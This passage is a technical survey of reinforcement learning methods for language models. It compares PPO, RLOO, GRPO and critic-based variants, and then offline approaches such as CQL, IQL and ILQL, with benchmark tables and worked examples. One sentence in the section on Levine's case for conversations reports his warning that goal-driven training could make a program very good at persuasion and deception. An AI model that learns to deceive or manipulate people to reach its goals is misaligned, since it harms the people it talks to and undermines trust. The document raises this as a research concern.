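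"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robotics tasks, including a version of the walker. Each run lasted a million steps. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82 and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. With no limit, the score was −0.39, because the policy did far worse than random on one task. This is good evidence that a policy needs some limit when it reuses data. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker, since each score comes from only three runs per task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30, but a more complicated algorithm called ACER had the best score at the end of training in 28. PPO's simplicity probably contributed as much to its popularity as its scores did.

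### Four networks in memory

With a language model, PPO usually keeps four networks in memory, while the walker needs only two:

| Network | Job | Changes during training? | Counterpart for the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | A small policy network |
| Critic | Predicts the final reward from each point in an answer | Yes | A small critic |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | No | A formula in the simulator |
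| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | None |

A walker policy of the size used in the PPO benchmark has about 5,700 weights, so adding a critic takes almost no extra memory. A language model's critic is typically another language model as large as the policy. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes of memory per weight, but a model in training takes roughly 16 with common settings, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. If the policy, the critic and the two frozen models have 7 billion weights each, they need about 250 gigabytes in total, including 112 for the critic.

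The critic's task is also harder, because the reward model gives only one score, at the end of the answer. From that score, the critic has to learn to evaluate unfinished arguments. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites this late scoring as a reason critics for language models are difficult to train.

### Going back to REINFORCE

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of PPO are needed to train a language model. They argued that PPO protects against the large, noisy updates that occur when a policy starts from random weights. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates should be smaller and less noisy. On this view, earlier experiments with REINFORCE on text, such as those of Ranzato and colleagues, failed because the networks started out too weak.

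"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) removed the parts of PPO one by one. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 steadily improved the reward, so training worked better the less it relied on the critic's predictions. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did no harm. The paper then treated each answer as a single action, which gives the same policy gradient, and replaced the critic with the average of past rewards.

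Their best method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), uses an estimator that Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. The model writes $k$ answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

An answer's baseline does not depend on that answer, so subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GPT-4 judged the trained models' outputs against reference summaries and against the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

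| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| REINFORCE with average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Llama exaggerates the difference. PPO's answers there averaged 16 tokens and RLOO's 61, which looks more like a failed PPO run than PPO at its best. On the summaries, which are a fairer test, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3 points, and RLOO beat it by 10 while generating four answers per prompt. At the least, a critic and clipping brought no visible benefit on short answers.

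### GRPO and groups of answers

DeepSeek had reached a similar design at about the same time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a version of PPO that uses less memory, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that it avoids a critic typically as large as the policy. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, a KL penalty. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and every token of an answer gets the same advantage:

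$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

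With four answers per prompt, subtracting the group mean gives exactly three-quarters of the leave-one-out advantage, so including an answer's own reward in the baseline changes only the size of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor differs between prompts. If one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage is 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under leave-one-out. If half of the 64 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 under GRPO and 0.51 under leave-one-out. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

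If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt except through any KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by storing recent answers with nonzero advantages and updating the model only when there are enough for a full batch. ByteDance's DAPO uses a similar method. Larger groups also help. When a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of four contains both right and wrong answers only 4% of the time, compared with 47% for a group of 64. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because the whole learning signal comes from comparing answers within the group.

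### Why text can do without a critic

Control researchers had already compared several attempts from the same starting point. TRPO had a variant called "vine", which returned a simulated robot to a state it had visited, tried several actions there and continued from each. Schulman and colleagues found that this gave much better advantage estimates for the same number of samples. But it needed many more simulator calls, and it does not work on a physical robot because nobody can return one to exactly the same mid-stride position.

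For text, restoring the state means supplying the same prompt again, and the hardware can generate all the answers in parallel. The group's average reward estimates the value of the prompt, so there is no need to train or store a second network as a critic. Dropping the critic helps less in robotics, where critics are tiny and resetting the robot often takes a lot of time or effort.

GRPO normally branches only at the prompt, whereas the vine method branched at many points along a run. GRPO therefore cannot identify which tokens in a successful answer contributed to its success. In a 5,000-token answer with one decisive insight, a digression gets the same advantage as the insight, and only averaging over many answers distinguishes their effects.

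Another group of variants changes how GRPO combines the probability ratios of the tokens in an answer. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces their arithmetic mean with a geometric one. If three tokens have a ratio of 1 and a fourth has a ratio of 5, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is about 1.5, so one unusual token has less influence.

### Critics for long reasoning

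The critic can be more useful on long answers, because there is more credit to divide. But PPO with its usual settings fails badly on them. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to write out long chains of thought (CoT). Its answers soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two habits that developers had carried over from earlier work.

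Researchers commonly started the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predicted value therefore rises as an answer nears completion, even if the reasoning is no better than expected, and each step is wrongly credited with an improvement. Early tokens also receive credit for the steps that follow, so they get more of this false credit than tokens near the end. Yuan and colleagues fixed the problem by training the critic on answers from a frozen policy before reinforcement learning began.

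The other habit was to set $\lambda$ to 0.95, as in robotics. When the critic learns from targets computed this way, the final reward's contribution shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end. At 100 tokens from the end, 0.6% of it remains, and at 1,000 tokens, almost none. The fix was to train the critic with $\lambda = 1$ and keep 0.95 for the policy. The lower value works for the policy because a well-trained critic's predictions already contain information about the final reward.

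The corrected algorithm, VC-PPO, did better than GRPO on the AIME:

| Method | Accuracy, 8k-token limit | Accuracy, 16k-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

At the same length limit, VC-PPO scored 41.9% and PPO 5.6%. The paper's introduction instead compares PPO's 5.6% with a VC-PPO score of 49.0%, which was measured at a different limit. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was specific to mathematics, the subject of most of the training data. On science questions GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%, and their programming scores were almost the same. The accuracy figures don't account for the compute and memory needed to train and store the critic.

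When Yuan and colleagues set the policy's own $\lambda$ to 1, accuracy fell to 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite, but their models' answers were short and their critic had none of these corrections. Together, the results suggest that a bad critic is worse than none, and that a good one becomes more useful as answers grow longer.

A month later, Yuan and others at ByteDance published VAPO, which combined the corrected critic with groups of answers and adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of each answer. Yang and colleagues found in a 2026 survey that methods without a critic still dominate. They describe critics trained on data from older or other policies, a standard tool in control, as largely unexplored for language models.

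### Is GRPO supervised learning?

Without a critic, GRPO looks a lot like a simpler family of methods in which a model learns from its own best answers. In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. Rejection sampling fine-tuning draws several answers per problem and trains once on the correct ones. RAFT repeats the cycle with the answers that score highest on a reward function, and ReST weights answers by their reward. These methods resemble the reward-weighted imitation that Peters and Schaal used on robot arms.

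Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is close to being a member of this family. Their derivation simplifies the GRPO objective in three steps:

1. They drop the KL penalty, which several recent recipes also leave out.
2. They assume that all the probability ratios stay within the clipping range, so clipping has no effect.
3. They use the fact that all tokens of an answer share one advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, each prompt then has only two advantages, a positive $A^+$ for correct answers and a negative $A^-$ for wrong ones.

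If the ratios are close to 1, and leaving aside a division by answer length, the gradient for one prompt is proportional to

$$A^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \; + \; A^- \sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The first sum is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The second makes its wrong answers less likely. For the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Samineni and colleagues replaced these weights with equal weights for right and wrong answers and called the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They tested it on grade-school mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

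| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mathematics | 0.07% | 55.9% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.05% | 37.7% | 44.0% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 22.7% | 78.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.09% | 71.4% | 53.6% | 0% | 65.9% |

On mathematics, the filtered method trained on both right and wrong answers stayed within two points of GRPO, including with two larger models. Training on wrong answers alone did about as well, which suggests that the models could already solve these problems and mainly had to stop doing something that spoiled their answers. On Countdown, however, the models learned nothing from wrong answers alone.

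The results do not support a strict equivalence. On Countdown, the larger model scored 5.5 points lower with the filtered method than with GRPO, and 18 points lower when it learned only from correct answers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights, trained on the grade-school problems and tested on harder ones, scored 49.4% with the filtered method and 34.0% with GRPO. Its score before training was 40.8%, so GRPO made it worse. The paper describes the filtered method as slightly better on this test, which understates the 15-point gap.

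A more basic objection is to calling the filtered method "supervised". In ordinary supervised learning, someone else supplies the examples, and they do not change as the model improves. With weights of +1 and −1, the filtered method is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Even training on correct answers alone is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, as long as the model writes fresh answers for every update. The derivation therefore proves equally well that filtered self-training is a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

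The equivalence also depends on rewards with only two values. A reward model gives graded scores, and a filter that keeps only the best answer discards the information in the other answers' scores. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT on the same number of answers per prompt. Averaged over their three settings, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons and RAFT won 56.1% with two answers per prompt. With four, RLOO won 61.9% and RAFT won 59.5%. RAFT's rewards also fell more when they added noise to the scores, because noise can change which answer scores highest.

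Samineni and colleagues suggest that, because of the equivalence, reinforcement learning may only refine abilities the pretrained model already has. The derivation cannot settle that question because it describes a single update, and a long series of updates can build on answers that the starting model would almost never have written. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained models on letter puzzles with a reward only for the final result, and the models learned new steps.

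Their explanation of answer length is more useful. GRPO's original objective divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown with GRPO, its wrong answers became much longer and its correct ones only slightly longer. When they trained it on correct answers alone, neither length changed much.

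This weakens the common view that longer answers are a sign that a model is learning to think harder. But the evidence comes from one small model on one puzzle, so it can't show how much of the growth in R1's answers had the same cause. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

### Old samples and mismatched software

In the largest training runs, much of the difficulty is keeping the hardware busy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between speed and fresh data. If training waits for every answer in a batch, one very long answer can hold up thousands of processors. For example, if most answers take one minute and the longest takes ten, most of the hardware is idle for nine minutes.

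In asynchronous training, some processors generate answers continuously while others update the model. This removes the waiting, but by the time an answer is complete, the policy has changed several times. Some systems load new weights partway through an answer, so different parts of it come from different versions of the model. The training is then partly off-policy, which is the situation PPO's ratios and clipping were designed for. Ahmadian and colleagues could leave out clipping because their samples came from a nearly current version of the model, so their result does not carry over to a system whose samples are many updates old.

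A second source of error is the small difference in probabilities between the program that generates answers and the one that computes updates. Since the exact correction breaks down on long answers, developers use partial ones. Lambert lists several in a lecture from December 2026:

- **Truncated importance sampling** applies a ratio to each token but caps it, for example at 2, so that a few tokens with extreme ratios cannot dominate an update.
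- **Routing replay** is for models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which ones a token goes through, so the training program reuses the choices made during generation.
- **Score centering**, which Han and Hu analyze, repairs the baseline. A baseline has no effect on the average update only if the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero, and they do so only when the samples come from exactly the policy in training. Score centering subtracts the average that is left over.

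None of this matters much for the simulated walker, because its policy is small enough for one program to run and train on the same machine.

### Reinforcement learning's share of the computing

These problems became more important as developers moved computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lambert compares the processor time that three models used:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
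|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, Reflection AI, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

Beam's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 processors for four weeks and produced more than 100 million trajectories, or about 40 per second. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate, because Thinking Machines Lab published how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. GPU-hours also overstate the shift, because reinforcement learning does a smaller share of the calculations than its share of GPU-hours suggests. It spends much of its time generating text, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does.

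The trend extends beyond these models. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Lambert cites, post-training rose from 5% of the combined computing of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

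## Offline reinforcement learning for language models

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings, whereas policy gradient training needs a constant supply of new answers. Roboticists wanted the offline approach because their trials are slow and expensive, and some of them later tried to apply it to language models using recorded human conversations. It has mostly remained a research topic for language models, although in 2026 researchers returned to value functions, which are central to the approach, to train models on long tasks.

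### Why roboticists wanted to learn from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself and its surroundings, and in driving or medicine an untrained policy could kill someone. Levine and colleagues also had a broader reason for training on existing data. Image and speech recognition had improved through training on ever larger datasets that researchers collected once and reused, whereas standard reinforcement learning gathers new data for every run. Levine and colleagues saw the popularity of simulators as a symptom of this need for new data. A researcher who could train a policy on existing recordings would often not need to build an accurate simulator and then transfer the policy to a real machine.

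Behavior cloning learns from recordings, but it can only copy them. Offline reinforcement learning aims to combine parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording shows a robot walking from the kitchen to the hall and getting stuck, and another shows it starting in the hall and reaching the bedroom. No recording shows a trip from the kitchen to the bedroom, but a value function can still find the route, because the second recording shows that the hall is a good place to be and the first shows how to get there.

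### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

Q-learning looks suitable because it is off-policy. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it trains $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including actions that don't appear in the recordings. Suppose the recordings contain two actions in $s'$, worth 10 and 12. A third, untested action would make the robot fall and is worth only 2, but the network estimates its value at 14. Q-learning then treats the state as worth 14 and passes the error back to earlier states, and the finished policy chooses the action that makes the robot fall. If the robot could keep acting during training, it would try the action, fall, and correct the estimate, but fixed data can't provide that correction.

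Taking the maximum also tends to select the largest overestimates. If ten actions are equally good and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. With 100,000 actions, a typical vocabulary size for a language model, it is 4.4 standard deviations too high.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured overestimation on recordings of a simulated hopping robot. A common safeguard is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest estimate. With 2 to 20 networks, this method still overestimated the policy's value by about 2,500 to 26 trillion points, on a task where discounted returns are at most in the hundreds.

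### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual squared error. In its most common version, the penalty is

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers the highest Q-values. The second term raises the values of recorded actions. In the example, with estimates of 10, 12 and 14 and the two recorded actions equally common, the penalty pushes the untested action's value down with a force of 0.87 and the recorded values up with forces of 0.48 and 0.38. The squared error holds the recorded values near their targets, but nothing holds up the untested one, so it falls until the policy no longer prefers it.

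If $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is provably no higher than its true value, at least when values are stored in a table or computed by some simple kinds of network. On the hopping robot, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points too low.

The table shows results for the simulated walker, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard off-policy algorithm from control, run here without collecting new trials.

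| Recordings | SAC | Behavior cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |
| Mediocre policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
| Random and expert policies mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

SAC learned nothing even from an expert's recordings, which shows how serious the problem is. The large gap between cloning and CQL in the table is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in general, because other researchers measured 75.3 for cloning and 72.5 for CQL on a newer version of the mediocre policy's recordings.

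### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that avoids evaluating actions absent from the recorded data. The simplest way to do this is to replace the maximum in the target with the value of the next recorded action. However, this estimates the value of the recorded behavior, including its mistakes, while the aim is to estimate the value of the best recorded actions.

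Implicit Q-learning (IQL) finds it with a lopsided loss. Let $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ be the amount by which a recorded action's value exceeds the estimate for the state. The expectile loss is

$$L^\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, this is ordinary squared error, and $V$ settles at the average. With $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so $V$ moves toward the best recorded actions. Suppose that in some state a quarter of the recorded actions are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0:

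| $\tau$ | Estimated value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 |

As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the maximum over recorded actions. Values close to 1 make training harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking tasks and 0.9 for mazes.

IQL then trains the Q-function with ordinary squared error toward $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. If an action succeeds by luck one time in four, its value should be the average over all four attempts. Applying the expectile loss to outcomes as well as actions would overvalue that action. Finally, IQL extracts a policy by behavior cloning, weighting each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q - V)}$, a variant of the weighting that Peters and Schaal had used on robot arms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a policy can improve on its data without maximizing over actions the data do not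 support.

The maze tests required stitching because a simulated four-legged robot had to cross mazes, and few or none of the recordings contained an efficient crossing. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Nine walking and running datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, all recordings | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Behavior cloning, best 10% of recordings | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
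| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

When the recorded data includes good runs, imitating the best tenth of the runs works almost as well as learning values. Value-based methods perform much better only when good runs are missing, as in the mazes. Whether offline reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort for language therefore depends on whether conversation data resembles the maze data in this respect.

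### Levine's case for conversations

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Levine argued in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning and language models can complement each other. Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote both CQL and IQL, reasons that a language model predicts the keys people press, so it is a model of human behavior. A reinforcement learning algorithm could use that model to anticipate how someone will respond, much as a robot's controller uses a model of physics. The algorithm could also supply the goal that text prediction lacks.

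Levine distinguishes this from RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In 2022, ChatGPT gave impressive answers but almost never asked a clarifying question. A system that pursues a goal over many turns would ask one if the answer made success more likely, even if people didn't like being asked. The reward could also come long after the conversation. A tutoring program, for example, might learn from its students' later exam scores, and it would be hard to credit those scores to any single message.

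Trial and error with real people would take too many conversations to repeat for every application. But people already do most of these jobs, and companies often have the records. Levine's main example is technical support, where one expert is friendly but not very technical, and another solves hard problems but is less charming. Cloning their successful conversations would teach a program to be friendly with angry customers and technical with difficult faults, but if neither expert had ever successfully helped an angry customer with a difficult fault, the program wouldn't learn how to do so.

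A value function could learn this by stitching. Suppose experts solve the problem in 20% of conversations with angry customers and 70% of conversations with calm ones. In one recording, the friendly expert asks about an angry customer's day and the customer relaxes, but the expert then gives the wrong advice. A filter for successful conversations would discard this recording. A value function learned step by step would estimate that the chance of success rose from 20% to 70% after the opening question and fell after the wrong advice. The program can then combine that opening with the other expert's repair.

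The argument is sound in principle but relies heavily on the data. Calm customers may succeed more often because their problems are easier, in which case calming someone down would help less than it appears to. A robot's sensors measure most of what determines its next state, whereas much of a conversation's state is in the speakers' minds. Levine acknowledges this difficulty, and also acknowledges that nobody knew how much pretraining would reduce the data needed. The method had worked with tens of thousands of interactions, but some tasks might provide only a handful. Levine also warns that a program trained this way could become very good at persuasion and deception, since these are effective ways to reach many goals.

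### Learning from recorded chats

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques et al., 2019) trained chat programs on recorded conversations between people and earlier programs. It computed rewards afterward from signs in the recordings, such as the sentiment of the person's replies. The algorithm was a form of Q-learning in which each action was a choice among about 20,000 words. It used a KL penalty to stay close to a pretrained language model, and it kept its estimates of future value deliberately low. In conversations with people, the resulting programs did significantly better than programs trained with earlier offline methods.

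The KL penalty served a different purpose here than in RLHF. It kept Q-learning away from words that were never tried in the recorded data, as CQL's penalty does for a robot's actions. But training required the pretrained model's probabilities throughout, which added complexity and another source of error.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL to text. They treat each token as an action and the whole text so far as the available information. Their method, ILQL, works as follows:

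1. Supervised fine-tuning trains one copy of a language model on all the recorded conversations, good and bad. This is the behavior model, $\pi_\beta$.
2. A second copy gets small additional networks that output values instead of text. At every position, they estimate $V$ for the text so far and $Q$ for each possible next token.
3. The program trains these values on the recordings with IQL's two losses. It takes targets from a third copy, a slowly updated average of the second, because targets that change quickly make training unstable.
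4. The program adds CQL's penalty to lower the values of tokens that the recordings did not use.
5. To write, the behavior model proposes probabilities for the next token, and the values adjust them:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the advantage in place of the reward. Suppose the behavior model begins a question with "Is" 70% of the time and "What" 30% of the time. If "Is" has an advantage of −1 and "What" an advantage of +1, then with $\beta = 1$ the probabilities become 24% and 76%.

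The same example shows why ILQL needs the conservatism term. A language model gives even absurd tokens a small probability. Suppose one has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the value network, which has never trained on that token in this position, wrongly estimates its advantage at +12. Multiplying the probability by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, would make the program choose the token 60% of the time. The conservatism term prevents this and takes little compute for text, because it equals the ordinary next-token loss with Q-values in place of the model's usual scores.

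IQL's last step, weighted cloning, worked less well on text, scoring somewhat lower in the test described below and being much more sensitive to the training settings. Adjusting the behavior model's probabilities also avoids training a separate policy and lets developers change $\beta$ without retraining.

### What ILQL achieved

The main test used Visual Dialogue, a game in which the program asks questions to identify a hidden picture. Another program answers them. The questioner loses a point for each turn in which it fails to identify the picture. In a second version, it also loses two points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no", and a third version extends this penalty to other uninformative replies such as "I can't tell". The questioner does not control the replies, so it has to learn which questions lead to penalties. All the models were versions of GPT-2 small.

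| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all conversations | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Supervised, best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The methods perform about equally on the standard reward because the people in the recordings already played well. ILQL's advantage grows as the reward differs more from what those people were trying to do, as the robot results would suggest.

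The row for single-step values matters most for Levine's argument. This method estimates how well the recorded conversations turned out and favors tokens with good outcomes. It does much less stitching than ILQL because it does not revise its values on the assumption that later choices will also improve. Most of the benefit still came from having a value function, since the single-step method achieves 94% of ILQL's gain over plain supervised training with the yes/no penalty and 88% with the wider penalty.

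Snell and colleagues gave a clearer demonstration with Wordle, a game with six attempts to guess a hidden word. They mixed games by a strong player with games by a second player who made the same first moves and then played badly. Averaging over these games makes the good opening look poor, so a method using single-step values avoids it, while ILQL learned its potential value. ILQL also did better on real games posted on Twitter, but the largest differences came from data designed to produce them.

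The last test used 4 million Reddit comments. When trained to avoid toxic language, ILQL and the single-step method wrote no comments that the toxicity filter flagged, while supervised training on only the nontoxic comments still produced some. For upvotes, where a comment earned 10 points if a separate network predicted a positive vote, ILQL scored 9.83, filtered supervised training 7.06 and the single-step method 6.23. But the upvote-trained model scored exactly −5 on toxicity for every comment, meaning the filter rated them all moderately toxic. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect a narrow style that the scoring network happens to rate highly.

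In the yes/no version of the picture game, ILQL also beat CQL applied to single tokens, which scored −7.32, and an adaptation of Jaques's method, which scored −10.05. The comparisons are useful, although Snell and colleagues ran all of them. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised methods, and it needs two networks to generate text.

### Later value-based methods

*LMRL-Gym*, a 2023 benchmark from much the same research group, offered eight text games and dialogue tasks for training over many turns. On several of the harder tasks, predicting the observed return worked better than ILQL, which suggests that learning value estimates from other value estimates becomes less reliable as the text becomes more complex.

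ArCHer (2024) tried to shorten the chain of values. As Yang and colleagues describe it, one level learns the value of whole utterances, and a second trains the choice of tokens within each utterance. A ten-turn conversation then has ten steps for the value function instead of several hundred. ArCHer collects new conversations but also reuses old ones, and it reported needing about a hundredth as many conversations as existing methods.

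Q-SFT (2024) addresses a different weakness, which is that the newly added value networks begin with no knowledge of language. It changes the supervised loss so that token probabilities represent Q-values, which lets training start from the pretrained model without additional parts. In tests on dialogue and on robot manipulation and navigation from images, it matched or beat earlier offline methods on most tasks.

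Q# (2025) returns to ILQL's approach of freezing the language model and using separate values to adjust its token scores. It learns the whole distribution of returns that the original model would obtain and uses this to calculate the optimal values under a KL penalty. On mathematics problems, it outperformed earlier methods of this kind while staying closer to the original model.

Another 2025 project, PNLC, is closer to Levine's proposal. It uses an IQL-style loss to train a small value function on recorded interactions, and a large language model then uses this function to revise its plans during tasks such as negotiation. The large model needs no training, so the method requires much less computation.

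### Why few developers adopted them

In June 2026, a survey by Yang and colleagues sorted research on language models into the standard categories of reinforcement learning. Most work used policy gradients without a critic, while off-policy critics, value-based methods and bootstrapping (learning one value estimate from another) were largely unexplored. Work in control mostly relies on critics and value-based methods, because plain policy gradients are usually too noisy there. The survey found no language model trained the way SAC does it, by having the policy follow the gradient of the critic's output.

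Vocabulary size partly explains this pattern. SAC suits the walker because torque varies continuously, so its critic can be used to estimate how a slightly larger torque would change the return. Tokens have no natural order, and the versions of SAC for discrete actions assume far fewer actions than a language model has tokens. Backpropagation through a huge critic would also take a lot of computation. Vocabulary size cannot explain the neglect of ILQL, however, because a network computes the values of all tokens in one pass, just as it computes their probabilities, and the expectile loss never takes a maximum over them.

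A stronger objection to ILQL is its memory use. It keeps three networks in memory during training and two when generating text. The second requirement matters more because developers pay for training once but pay to run the extra network for every answer. DPO also learns from fixed data, but it trains no value function and produces a single ordinary language model. Where developers only want answers that people prefer, ILQL's extra networks are hard to justify.

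Value functions are also hard to train well. Combining off-policy data, neural networks and bootstrapping, which textbooks call the deadly triad, can make value estimates diverge. *ProAct* (2026) identifies the amount of data needed as another difficulty. A small control policy can quickly collect the millions of steps that an accurate critic needs, but a language model is far too slow to do this on long tasks.

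The most important reason is probably that fresh samples are easy to generate. Avoiding new trials makes offline methods harder to use in many ways, and a new trial on a mathematics problem takes only some computing time. Fresh samples also usually give better results. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which online and partly online training consistently and substantially outperformed training on fixed data, although another study found that DPO alone still gave meaningful gains in reasoning.

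Developers have borrowed one off-policy technique from control, the replay of old data, but they use it within policy gradient methods. For example, ARPO, a method for training models that operate graphical interfaces, stores past successful attempts. When every new attempt in a group fails, ARPO adds a stored success to the group so that the model can still learn from it.

Fresh samples become harder to collect when a trial takes hundreds of tool calls or when the other party is a person. Yang and colleagues caution that not every gap in their map is an opportunity, but this explanation implies that value functions should become more useful as tasks get longer.

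### Critics for long agent tasks

Several papers from 2026 support that prediction. They bring back value functions, but they train on fresh attempts rather than on recordings alone. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) trained models on tasks with dozens or hundreds of tool calls. The model periodically replaces its history with a summary, and FOCUS treats each summary as a state. A critic estimates the value of each state, and the program can return to a state and run the task again from there.

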